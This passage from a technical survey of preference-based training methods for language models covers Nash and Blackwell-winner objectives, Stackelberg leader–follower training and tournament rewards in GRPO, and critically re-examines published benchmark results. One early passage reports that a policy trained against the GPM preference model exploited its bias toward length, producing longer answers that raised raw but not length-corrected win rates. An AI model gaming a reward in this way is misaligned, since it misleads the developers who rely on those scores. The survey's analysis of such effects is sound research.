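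With a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds game is ordinary reward maximisation, which GPO carries out in small steps. In the experiments, GPO with a Bradley–Terry model was 2.2 points ahead of SPPO with the smaller reward model and 2.2 points behind with the larger one. SPPO's game over win rates therefore had no consistent advantage over maximising the reward.

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with each method, using either a Bradley–Terry reward model or GPM as the judge. The table shows AlpacaEval results after the third round. They give response lengths in tokens, but the figures look more like characters.

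| Method, size of judge | Length-controlled: Bradley–Terry → GPM | Raw: Bradley–Terry → GPM | Length: Bradley–Terry → GPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 40.0% → 36.1% | 42.1% → 45.6% | 2,136 → 2,498 |
| GPO, 2B | 42.2% → 37.7% | 44.2% → 48.3% | 2,151 → 2,582 |
| SPPO, 8B | 42.6% → 39.5% | 40.9% → 41.6% | 1,948 → 2,385 |
| GPO, 8B | 40.4% → 39.0% | 38.6% → 41.5% | 1,969 → 3,249 |

After two rounds of training, GPM had a higher raw win rate than Bradley–Terry in all four comparisons, but a lower length-controlled one, and its answers were 17 to 65% longer. Zhang and colleagues highlight the raw win rates and conclude that GPM outperforms Bradley–Terry. After one round, GPM was still ahead on the length-controlled measure in two of the four comparisons. The likeliest explanation is that GPM rewarded length more strongly, and the policy exploited this further in each round.

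*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* reports the same pattern, but its SPPO and GPO results match those in the GPM paper to two decimal places, so they are almost certainly the same runs and not independent evidence. It also reports results for DPO and for SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model. Neither method uses a reward model or seeks an equilibrium. DPO scored 40.3% on the length-controlled measure, and SimPO scored 44.7%, higher than every SPPO and GPO run in the table.

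That paper's own method, GPRL, uses GPM for group-relative reinforcement learning. It reached 56.5% with answers averaging only 1,600 on the same length scale, so GPM doesn't always lead to long answers. GPRL compares responses separately in each of GPM's planes and rescales the results before combining them. It scored 44.2% with one plane and 56.5% with three. A single plane can represent a cycle, although the researchers treat the one-plane version as a scalar reward. The 12-point gain from adding planes therefore doesn't show a benefit from representing cycles.

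Huang and colleagues combine their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) with a training method called Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO), which starts with clear, widely shared preferences and gradually adds subtler ones. With a preference model based on Gemma-2B, the policy reached a peak length-controlled win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval and 46.8% on Arena-Hard, ahead of SPPO with Bradley–Terry or GPM. This is more encouraging than the GPM results because the lead holds after length correction. But the main comparison changes both the preference model and the training schedule, so it doesn't show which one helped. "Peak" also suggests that the score is the best of several checkpoints, which tends to overstate a method's performance.

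### Image models and the state of the field in 2026

In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) adapt INPO to diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. Their method, Diff.-NPO, generates pairs of images with the previous policy, asks a judge which is better, and trains the new policy to favour the winner while staying close to both the previous policy and the original model. They report that it outperformed existing preference-based methods on two text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, with training data from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between images.

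Diff.-NPO replaces INPO's squared loss with a logistic one. When the pairs are random, INPO's fixed target recovers the exact win rates, whereas the logistic loss guarantees only that responses with higher win rates gain more. Hu and colleagues motivate the method by the failure of Bradley–Terry on cycles, but each update still fits a Bradley–Terry model to samples from the previous policy, with the new policy's log-ratios as the rewards. The method can still respond to a cycle from round to round, as iterative DPO can.

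The 2024 language-model results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2026, GPRL still trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, but beating that benchmark's baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, no longer shows that a model is near the frontier. On the newer Arena-Hard v2, none of the methods GPRL tested won more than 1.3% of comparisons. DPO and SPPO tied at 0.9%, so the benchmark couldn't separate them at this model size.

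Researchers are still revising the methods. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that SPPO's win-rate margins are poorly calibrated, and adjusts them by how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning. A judge may confidently prefer one of two answers that say nearly the same thing, and SPPO would then push their probabilities far apart.

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) identify a more basic problem in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*. They show that the regret of standard iterative methods (their accumulated shortfall during training) can grow exponentially as the KL penalty τ shrinks. Self-play can make a useful response too rare to sample, as happened to B in the running example. Their method, ENPO, adds adversarial exploration to the updates, and DENPO is a simpler version for fine-tuning language models.

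## What targets other than the Nash equilibrium have been proposed?

The methods so far all use a game in which two policies answer at the same time and a single overall preference decides who wins. Other researchers have changed the game. Some judge each criterion separately and count only the worst result. Others let the second player see the first player's answer, replace the players with a random walk over responses, or add more players.

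### Several criteria and a theorem that fails

In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang and colleagues keep the criteria on a checklist separate, because merging them can itself create a cycle. Their judge gives a win probability for each criterion, and a policy's result against an opponent is the lowest of these probabilities.

Suppose there are two responses, X and Y, and X always wins on accuracy while Y always wins on brevity. If the policy must commit first, its best choice is to give each response half the time. It then wins only 25% of the time on accuracy against an opponent who always answers X, and only 25% on brevity against one who always answers Y. If the opponent commits first, the policy can copy the opponent and win 50% on both criteria. The value of the game is therefore 25% or 50%, depending on who commits first.

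With a single criterion, von Neumann's minimax theorem rules this out. The theorem requires the payoff to be linear in each player's mixture, and the lowest of several win rates isn't linear. In the example, the policy's lowest win rate is 25% against either X or Y alone, but 50% against an even mix of the two. David Blackwell showed in 1956 that the theorem doesn't carry over to games with several payoffs. The proof that one policy can stand in for both players depends on the theorem, so self-play loses its justification here.

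Bhatia and colleagues (2020) built a target for this setting and named it after Blackwell. They start with a demand that the policy win at least a share p of comparisons on every criterion, against every opponent. For p of one half or more, the demand is usually impossible, so they choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. This Blackwell winner is

argmax over π of min over k and π' of P^k(π≻π')

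where P^k is the win rate on criterion k. With one criterion, it is the Nash equilibrium. If accuracy, clarity and brevity rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB with certainty, it gives each response a third of the time and guarantees only a 1 in 6 win rate.

Judging a policy by its worst criterion makes sense when each criterion is something a good answer must satisfy, but it is harder to defend when the criteria are matters of taste. If nine criteria favour X and a tenth favours Y, each with certainty, the Blackwell winner still chooses X and Y with equal probability.

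### The Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner

Finding the worst opponent for a language model would require training a second model against it. Zhang and colleagues instead penalise the opponent for moving away from the reference policy. On each prompt, the value of a policy is

V(π) = min over k and π' of [P^k(π≻π') + β · KL(π' ‖ π_ref)]

and the policy with the highest average value is the Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner. They describe it as a policy that does well against others in its "local neighborhood". The neighbourhood is really the reference policy's, and nothing in the definition keeps the trained policy itself nearby.

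The running example, treated as a single criterion with a uniform reference policy, shows how much depends on β.

| Penalty β on the opponent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| 0.01 | 19% | 14% | 67% |
| None | 17% | 17% | 67% |

A strong penalty holds the opponent at the reference policy, and the best reply to a fixed opponent is the Borda winner, A. As the penalty weakens, the solution moves to the Nash equilibrium. At β = 0.1, it gives B zero probability, whereas the Nash game with the same penalty on both players gives B 13%.

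### How PROSPER trains a policy

PROSPER (Preference-based Optimization with a Single Player over Entire Rubrics) removes two of the three choices in this game, leaving only the policy to train.

It first solves for the opponent. For a fixed policy and criterion, the worst penalised opponent has an exact formula:

π'(y') ∝ π_ref(y') · exp(−P^k(π≻y')/β)

This opponent is the reference policy, reweighted towards the responses that do best against π. Substituting it back gives the policy's value on criterion k as −β · ln E[exp(−P^k(π≻y')/β)], where the average runs over responses from the reference policy. The trainer can estimate this value from samples, without training an opponent.

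This value is concave in the weights on the checklist items, so it is lowest when all the weight is on one item. The trainer then estimates the value for each item and keeps the lowest. The worst item can differ between prompts and can change as the policy improves.

Finally, each response z gets a score g(z), its average win probability on that item against the reference samples. Samples that do well against the current policy count for more. If the policy wins 40% against one sample and 70% against another, and β is 0.1, the first gets 95% of the weight. The network then minimises

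[(1/η) · (ln(π(z)/π_t(z)) − ln(π(z')/π_t(z'))) − (g(z) − g(z'))]²

with z from the current policy and z' from the reference. As in Direct Nash Optimization, comparing two responses cancels the normaliser.

Zhang and colleagues prove that one of the policies from T rounds comes within about √(1/T) + √(Cε) of the best possible value, where ε is the regression error and C is the largest ratio of the target's probability for a response to the reference's. C can be very large because the target's definition puts no penalty on the trained policy, so the target can concentrate on a long answer to which the reference gives a probability of e^−300. The bound is then uninformative unless the regression is almost perfect.

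### PROSPER's results

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on WildChecklists prompts with Qwen3-14B as the judge. The judge scored each pair ten times per item, five times in each order. Scoring took about 800 GPU-hours per round, compared with roughly 55 for generating responses and updating the model.

The main baseline was RLCF, the earlier checklist method. There were also two simpler variants of PROSPER. The joint variant uses one verdict on the whole checklist, and the fixed-opponent variant always compares against the reference policy. GPT-5-mini judged both benchmarks, so the AlpacaEval scores aren't comparable with earlier ones from GPT-4-Turbo.

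| Model | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, joint verdict | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

PROSPER leads on three of the four measures, but some of its leads are smaller than they first appear. Its 6.8-point gain over the untrained model on Arena-Hard falls to 1.9 after correcting for style, which is small for a benchmark of 500 questions. The researchers also used Arena-Hard to decide how many training pairs to keep, so that score is biased somewhat upward. They reimplemented the RLCF baseline themselves and call its performance comparable to the published RLCF model, but the published model scored 28.1 on length-controlled AlpacaEval,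 11 points higher than the reimplementation. PROSPER still beats the published model by 9.5 points.

Judging items separately added five points on Arena-Hard but none on AlpacaEval, where the joint variant was slightly better after length correction. The same variant did badly on the 3B model, with a length-controlled score of 7.4, compared with 12.8 for the untrained model and 20.9 for PROSPER. Each setting was run only once, so we can't tell which result is typical.

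The comparison with the fixed-opponent variant is more informative about cycles. Against a fixed opponent, each response has one win rate per criterion, so a cycle within a criterion can't affect training. Letting the opponent adapt added 1.6 points on Arena-Hard and about 4 on AlpacaEval for the 7B model, and about one point on each measure for the 3B model. These gains are an upper estimate of what handling cycles contributed, since an adaptive opponent also changes training when preferences are consistent. The opponent had little room to adapt, with only two reference samples per estimate.

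As a side effect, the 7B model's score fell from 71.2 to 69.5 on IFEval, which checks instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. This happened even though the method was trained on checklists. Only the fixed-opponent variant improved, to 73.8. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the score fell from 68.4 to 66.0, and RLCF and the other variants lost about as much. Scores on three tests of knowledge and common sense stayed within half a point.

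### Answering second

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, keep a single overall preference but make the players take turns. The name comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first. A leader policy π gives an answer y. A follower policy ω sees that answer and gives another, y', trying to beat it. The objective is

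max over π, min over ω of E[P(y≻y') + τ_F · KL(ω ‖ ω_ref) − τ_L · KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

In the Nash game, the opponent knows the leader's mixture of responses but not which one it will draw. In the leader-follower game, the follower sees the actual response, so the leader gains nothing by mixing. Without penalties, its best choice is the response whose worst defeat is by the smallest margin, which is the one the Simpson–Kramer rule picks.

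In the running example, the follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. The leader wins 40% of the time with either A or C, so it is indifferent between them. With both penalties at 0.1 and uniform reference policies, the leader plays A 50% of the time, C 46% and B 3%. It can guarantee a win rate of only 40%, compared with 50% at the Nash equilibrium, because its opponent has more information.

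The follower's answer isn't always better overall. If the leader says C, the follower says B, which loses to A 90% of the time.

Pásztor and colleagues see the lack of mixing as an advantage where users need consistent answers. In their example, three groups of annotators rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, and no group is a majority. The leader always gives the favourite of the largest group. If the groups are 40%, 35% and 25% of the population, the leader gives A, while the Nash equilibrium gives A 50%, B 20% and C 30% of the time. But when the groups are almost equal, a small shift in their sizes can switch the leader's answer, the same instability that affects reward models.

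They also argue that the follower helps a user who rejects an answer and asks for another. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the user belongs to one of them. Independent draws from the Nash mixture find the user's favourite within two tries 56% of the time and within three tries 70% of the time. The leader and follower together find it within two tries 67% of the time and within three tries 100% of the time, because the follower moves around the cycle. But a model that never repeated an answer would do equally well, so the example shows the value of avoiding repeats more than the value of knowing the cycle.

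### Training the leader and follower

The training method, StackelbergGDA, uses one network for both roles. As the leader, the network receives only the prompt, and as the follower, it also receives the leader's answer and an instruction to improve it. The follower learns faster than the leader, so the leader trains against a nearly optimal reply. The convergence guarantee covers only the average of the policies, and only when each policy is stored as a table.

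For the main tests, Pásztor and colleagues trained five reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They defined the preference for one response over another as the share of the five models that favoured the first. Each reward model ranks consistently, so any cycle comes from combining their preferences, as in Condorcet's paradox. Of the groups of 20 responses, 57% contained a cycle. This training signal was probably more cyclic than an ordinary judge's would be in small groups, so it is a fair place to look for a benefit.

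The comparison with Nash-MD, trained on the same preferences, depends on model size.

| Starting model | Leader against Nash-MD | Follower against Nash-MD | Follower against its own leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.3% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.7% | 51.1% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2% | 49.3% | 68.8% |

Pásztor and colleagues write that the follower consistently outperforms the baselines, but its lead over Nash-MD disappears in the larger models. The follower also has the benefit of a second attempt. Nash-MD doesn't gain from a second attempt without further training. When the 0.5B version tried to improve its own answers, the new answers won 49% of the time, whereas the Stackelberg follower improved those same answers 60% of the time, so the follower learned something that prompting alone doesn't provide.

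The preferences were a poor guide to quality. Two of the five reward models favoured short, simple answers. The 1.5B model scored highest, about 85% against the untrained model, in a setting that produced brief replies with almost no content and a request for details.

Pásztor and colleagues also trained an 8B model, Tulu 3, with a 70B pairwise judge. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 8.8% to 35.0% as the leader and 44.6% as the follower, compared with 33.4% for DPO from the same starting point. On IFEval, the starting model scored 67.5%, the leader 71.7% and the follower 61.9%. The untrained model scored 59.9% when asked to improve its own answers, so the follower's loss comes from the answer-improvement format, and training recovered 2 points of it.

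### A random walk over responses

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* uses the long-run distribution of a random walk over responses as its target. At each step, the walk moves from the current response y to y' with probability proportional to ω_ref(y') · exp(P(y'≻y)/τ), which is the follower's best reply to y with a penalty.

Unlike simple self-play, the walk converges to one distribution from any start and at a geometric rate, however strong the cycle. The paper also proves that its target is close to the penalised Nash equilibrium when the cyclic part of the preferences is small. In that case, the first step of either method is ordinary reward training, where each response's reward is its average preference under the reference policy. The second step adds the main correction for cycles, and later steps change little. This prediction is useful to trainers who can run only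 two or three rounds, but the paper tests it only on simulated preferences and trains no language model. Sampling from the conditional distribution, which the method needs at every step, remains an open problem.

When the cycle is strong, the two targets diverge. In the running example with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the walk settles at 38% A, 25% B and 37% C, while the penalised Nash equilibrium is 39% A, 13% B and 48% C. As τ shrinks, the walk moves around the cycle almost without pause, and each share approaches a third regardless of the margins.

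### More than two players

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that training against a single opponent makes a policy oscillate and explore too narrowly. In their game, each of n policies is trained to beat all the others while staying close to the reference policy. The update multiplies the geometric mean of the opponents' probabilities for a response by the exponential of that response's average win rate against them.

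Despite the extra players, the target is the same. If all players share one judge and their payoffs are average pairwise win rates, an equilibrium policy shared by all of them must be a best reply to copies of itself, which is the two-player condition. If they also start from the same policy, the update reduces to the simple self-play rule, so the last policy cycles and the guarantee again covers only the average policy. In practice, the opponents are earlier versions of the policy, each given a weight. Wu and colleagues report better results than earlier Nash methods on instruction-following benchmarks. They also propose a version in which the players have different judges. This version could have a different target, but it has no formal guarantee.

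### Clean cycles and Condorcet winners

These proposals differ most in what they return on a cycle, and some can also miss a Condorcet winner. The table uses the running example for the cycle and treats it as one criterion.

| Target | Clean cycle | Condorcet winner exists |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, two or more players with one judge | A 17%, B 17%, C 67% | Always the winner |
| Blackwell winner | Same as Nash | Always the winner |
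| Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner | From always A (strong penalty) to the Nash mixture (weak) | The winner if the penalty is weak, the Borda winner if it is strong |
| Stackelberg, no penalty | Leader: A or C. Follower: C or B | Both give the winner |
| Random walk, weak penalty | A third each | Usually the winner, but a strong cycle can trap the walk |

The walk gets trapped only when the cycle has wide margins. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.9, and a fourth response, D, beats each of them with probability 0.6, which makes it the Condorcet winner. From A, the walk is much more likely to move to C than to D, so it keeps going round the cycle. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the walk gives D only 8% of the time, against 48% for the penalised Nash equilibrium. As the penalty weakens, D's share rises towards 100% under the Nash equilibrium and falls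 towards zero under the walk.

When there are several criteria, a Condorcet winner in the combined preference may not be the Blackwell winner, for example when nine criteria favour X and one favours Y. If X and Y are the only responses, the Blackwell winner is always X only if X wins on every criterion.

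## What does a round-robin win rate optimise in group-relative reinforcement learning?

Group-relative reinforcement learning (GRPO) can use a pairwise judge without the special losses of SPPO or INPO. The judge compares every pair of responses in a group, and the trainer rewards each response with its share of wins. On average, that reward is the response's win rate against the policy's own responses, so this is plain self-play, which circles the Nash equilibrium when preferences are cyclic. Many implementations also divide the rewards by their standard deviation, which gives extra weight to the groups with the most circular preferences. In tournaments that skip most of the comparisons, the winner can depend on which responses are paired.

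### The round-robin reward

With K responses per prompt, the judge compares K(K−1)/2 pairs, and response k gets the reward

r_k = Σ P(y_k≻y_j) / (K−1)

where the sum runs over the other K−1 responses. If the judge returns a plain winner instead of a probability, r_k is the fraction of its comparisons that the response won. GRPO then subtracts the group mean.

The group's mean reward is always one half, because each comparison adds one point to the group's total and the win rates of K responses therefore sum to K/2. A policy that writes gibberish gets the same average reward as one that writes excellent answers, so the training reward curve, which developers normally watch for signs of progress, stays flat.

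Other tournament rewards have a milder version of this problem. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that its reward curve doesn't show whether training has converged, because each response competes only against others from the same policy. It measures progress on a separate benchmark instead. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives neither response a point for a tie, so its round-robin mean is one half minus half the share of ties. A rise in that mean would show only that the judge had declared fewer ties.

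### The expected update

Consider one response y in the group. The other K−1 responses are independent draws from the same policy, so the average reward for y is P(y≻π), its win rate against the current policy. The mean that GRPO subtracts is the constant ½. The average update is therefore

K · E[(P(y≻π) − ½) · ∇ ln π(y)]

with y drawn from π. Here ∇ ln π(y) is the change in the network's parameters that makes y more likely. Apart from the factor K, this is the gradient of the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself, which is the definition of self-play.

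*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result from a general theorem about rewards that depend on the other responses in the group. It splits any pairwise reward into a symmetric part, which stays the same when the two responses swap places, and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign. If the judge's probabilities P(y≻y') and P(y'≻y) add up to 1, the symmetric part is ½ for every pair. This constant has no effect on the update, because the policy's response probabilities must still add up to 1. The antisymmetric part is the margin, P(y≻y') − ½, and its average over the policy's responses drives the update.

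Gao and colleagues also prove that an update with an antisymmetric part is generally not the gradient of any objective. Each step improves the policy's win rate against the current copy, but the copy then changes, and no single function of the policy rises throughout training. The policy's win rate against itself cannot be such a function because it is one half for every policy.

For three responses, the sum of the margins around the triple measures how far the update is from being a gradient. In the running example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6. For a Bradley–Terry judge with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.69, it is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.19, or about 0.01. The lack of an objective doesn't by itself mean that training will cycle. The Bradley–Terry update isn't exactly a gradient, but the response with the highest reward always has the highest win rate against the policy, so training still moves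 towards it.

Suppose the policy stores one number θ(y), called a logit, for each response y, and gives y a probability π(y) proportional to exp(θ(y)). Gao and colleagues' formulas then imply that the logit of y changes in proportion to π(y) · (P(y≻π) − ½). The simple self-play rule is the same except that it lacks the factor π(y), so a rare response recovers more slowly under GRPO, even when it has the highest win rate.

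This factor doesn't stop the circling. In the running example, the sum of π*(y) · exp(−θ(y)) over the three responses, where π* is the equilibrium, behaves as the KL divergence did under the simple rule. It stays constant with infinitely small steps and grows with every finite one. The update leaves the sum of the logits unchanged, and for a given sum of logits this quantity is lowest at the equilibrium, so the policy still circles slowly outwards.

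### Why the corrected estimator gives no signal

Gao and colleagues mainly address a different problem, which is that subtracting the group mean can change the objective when a response's reward depends on its groupmates. A response's effect on its groupmates' rewards has a weight of +1 in the true gradient of the group's total reward, but a weight of −1/(K−1) in GRPO, where K is the group size. GRPO therefore favours responses that lower their groupmates' rewards.

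The Team-GRPO correction credits each response with K times the change it makes to the group's mean reward. For a round-robin win rate, that mean is one half with or without the response, so every response gets zero credit. Zero is correct here because the group's total reward is fixed, so no change in the policy can raise it.

The Team-GRPO experiments therefore provide little evidence about pairwise judges. They used a 9-billion-parameter model, trained to give varied answers or to match the distribution of answers in opinion surveys. With two samples per question, GRPO raised the squared error on the surveys from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. A group of responses can do better or worse as a whole on these tasks, but not in a round robin, where each win for one response is a loss for another.

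Gao and colleagues prove that the policy update from a within-group win rate rotates. If the judge's preferences cycle, this rotation can keep the policy from converging. In a table of published methods, they describe the within-group win rate used by Pref-GRPO, a method for image models, as "harmless alone". This is correct about the baseline, since subtracting a constant can't change the average update, but it overlooks the rotation.

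Adding another reward, such as a score for correct formatting, changes the win rate's relative weight. In a group of K responses, subtracting the group mean multiplies the average update from the other reward by (K−1)/K, because each response's own score is part of that mean. The win-rate update doesn't shrink, because the mean win rate is constant. Relative to the other reward, the win rate therefore counts K/(K−1) times as much as the trainer intended, which is twice as much with two responses and 14% more with eight.

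### Two worked groups

Suppose a group contains responses A, B, C and D. A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. A, B and C each win two of their three comparisons, while D wins none, so the rewards are 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 0. After subtracting the mean, A, B and C each get +1/6 and D gets −1/2. GRPO therefore makes D less likely and reinforces the other three equally.

As with Bradley–Terry rewards, the strength of a balanced cycle makes no difference. The cycle is harmless as long as its members appear equally often in the group.

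That balance depends on the mix of responses in the group. The table shows the round-robin rewards for groups of eight in the running example.

| Copies of A, B, C | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Favoured response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.50 | A |
| 6, 1, 1 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.57 | C |
| 1, 1, 6 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 | B |
| 1, 6, 1 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.43 | A |

The favoured response moves round the cycle as the mix shifts, just as it did under simple self-play.

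A group of six with one A, one B and four Cs matches the equilibrium exactly, and every response in it gets a reward of one half. Random groups drawn from the equilibrium policy usually have a slightly different mix, so each still moves the policy a little, although these updates average out to zero.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO also divides each group's mean-centred rewards by their standard deviation, as do ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO. The division is meant to keep updates similar in size across prompts, but in a round robin it gives the most weight to the groups in which the judge was least consistent.

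This follows from the Kendall–Smith formula. If the judge returns a plain winner for every pair and declares no ties, the variance of the number of wins per response is

(K² − 1)/12 − 2c/K

where c is the number of cyclic triples in the group. The variance is highest when the verdicts form a perfect ranking, and every cyclic triple lowers it by the same amount. For a group of eight:

| Cyclic triples (of 56) | Standard deviation of the rewards | Value of one extra win after division |
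|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 14 (coin-flip average) | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 20 (maximum) | 0.07 | 2.00 |

In the most circular group of eight possible, four responses win four comparisons each and the other four win three each. Dividing by the standard deviation makes that one-win difference count more than four times as much as it would in a perfectly ranked group. The effect is small at a cycle rate of 5%, or about three triples. Without this division, win rates in circular groups stay close to one half and have little influence on the policy. Gao and colleagues leave out the division in their main experiments, as does Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO.

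Near-ties cause the same problem when the judge returns probabilities. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.62, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.6. The rewards for A, B and C are 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50, but normalising by the group mean and standard deviation gives A +1.22 and B −1.22. A would also get +1.22 if it were certain to beat both others and B were certain to beat C.

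ArenaRL describes a similar failure with judges that score each response separately. As the policy improves, the scores in a group bunch together, and the division turns the judge's random errors into large updates. ArenaRL instead ranks the responses and assigns evenly spaced rewards from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst. This gives every group the same spread of rewards, but it also hides near-ties. In the group of A, B, C and D, sorting by win share must put the tied responses A, B and C in some order. After division, the three would get +1.34, +0.45 and −0.45, although they won equally often, and D would get −1.34. Dividing the win shares themselves would give +0.58 to each of A, B and C, and −1.73 to D.

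Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also move the equilibrium. With two responses per group and a judge that returns probabilities, the division keeps only the sign of the margin, so a win probability of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99. The policy is then trained on the win-or-lose game, whose equilibrium gives A, B and C a third each, instead of the game over win probabilities. With three responses per group, the average update is zero at a policy between the two equilibria.

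| Group size | Share of A, B, C without division | Share of A, B, C with division |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17%, 17%, 67% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 3 | 17%, 17%, 67% | 26%, 26%, 48% |

The gap should narrow as groups grow, because the mix of responses in a large group is close to the policy's. For groups of two, dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't move the equilibrium if the judge gives one random verdict per pair, because a response that wins with probability P then scores +1 or −1, with an average of 2P − 1.

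Gao and colleagues measured such a shift in a test with a diversity bonus. With four responses per group, their trained model gave the best option 88% of the time without division and 70% with it. With eight, the figures were 80% and 72%. The reward wasn't a win rate, so these results support the mechanism but not the size of the shift for a pairwise judge.

### What larger groups change

Without division, the average update from a round robin points in the same direction at every group size. A larger group gives a more precise estimate of each response's win rate but doesn't remove the rotation. The noise column below shows the standard deviation of the win share for a response that beats the policy half the time, assuming the judge gives one random verdict per pair.

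| Group size K | Pairs to compare | Judge calls in both orders | Noise in one response's win share | Weight of the win rate against another reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 0.19 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 120 | 240 | 0.13 | 1.07 |

Doubling the group from 8 to 16 reduces the noise by about a third and requires more than four times as many comparisons.

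In the ArenaRL experiments, larger groups gave higher win rates. ArenaRL trained Qwen3-8B to plan trips with search and navigation tools, and measured its win rate against reference answers from strong proprietary models. The model won 16.4% of comparisons before reinforcement learning, 20.8% after training with groups of two, and 41.8% with groups of 16. But at the reported settings, groups of 16 also meant twice as many responses per training step as groups of eight, so the better score may come partly from the extra data.

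### What cheaper tournaments give up

Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation when each response is a long report or a record of many tool calls. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods meant to need fewer comparisons. One earlier method runs a knockout, which the paper describes as needing roughly n log n comparisons for n responses, and another compares each response with a single reference, which takes about n. In small groups, a method with a lower growth rate can still need more comparisons. The knockout method, RRM, samples four competitors for each of eight responses, making 32 comparisons per prompt, while a full round robin needs only 28.

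Song and colleagues propose a judge that writes a critique of each response and then scores it on its own, so eight responses need eight evaluations. In their reinforcement-learning runs, the judge took 210 seconds per training step, compared with 560 for a pairwise judge. It took 22 more hours to train but later saved 61 hours. If each response gets one score, the rewards within a group also can't cycle.

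Zhang and colleagues kept pairwise comparisons and tested five ways of arranging them, all with groups of eight. Their judge reads each pair of responses in both orders, including the reasoning and tool calls, and adds up the scores.

- In a round robin, every response meets every other.
- In anchor-based ranking, every response meets one reference, which the policy produces by always choosing the most likely next token.
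- In a seeded knockout, the anchor comparisons decide the draw. The top seed meets the bottom seed, and losers drop out.
- In double elimination, the draw is random and a response drops out after two losses.
- In a Swiss system, responses with the same record meet in each of about three rounds.

The table's comparison counts are for eight responses. The paper lists the Swiss system as using N log N comparisons, but three rounds of four matches make 12.

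| Design | Comparisons | Average win rate on the travel benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor-based ranking | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout nearly matched the round robin with half the comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues used it for the rest of their experiments. It beat the round robin by three to four points on two of the five types of travel request, and they suggest that seeding filters out noise. But each type has only 50 test prompts, so chance could explain these leads. The gap between the round robin and the anchor is larger, and is better evidence that a single reference loses information.

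The round robin has been called the "gold standard" for ranking a group, which is reasonable if the judge's verdicts are noisy readings of a true order. When preferences cycle, there is no true order, and the round robin is only one way to summarise the verdicts. A design that uses fewer comparisons isn't necessarily wrong if it disagrees with the round robin.

### Repeated knockouts

Tournament-GRPO reduces the effect of a lucky draw by repeating the knockout M times, reshuffling each time. A response gets one point for each match it wins. The trainer rescales the points so that the best response in the group has 1 and the worst 0, adds a point for correct formatting, and divides by the standard deviation. If every response is correctly formatted, the division cancels the rescaling.

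Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports with web search, using a 72B model from the same family to judge groups of eight responses. They compared repeated knockout tournaments with a full round robin on Deep Research Bench.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time (hours) | Score after epoch 1 | Score after epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 28 | 88.6 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
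| 1 knockout | 7 | 59.7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| 2 knockouts | 14 | 62.9 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| 3 knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| 4 knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| 8 knockouts | 56 | – | 46.98 | 53.84 |

Three knockouts beat the round robin by six points after the first epoch, using a quarter fewer judge calls, but trailed it by nearly three points after the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that the best design depends on the stage of training. Much of the variation may be noise, though, because each result comes from a single training run and the scores don't rise steadily with the number of knockouts.

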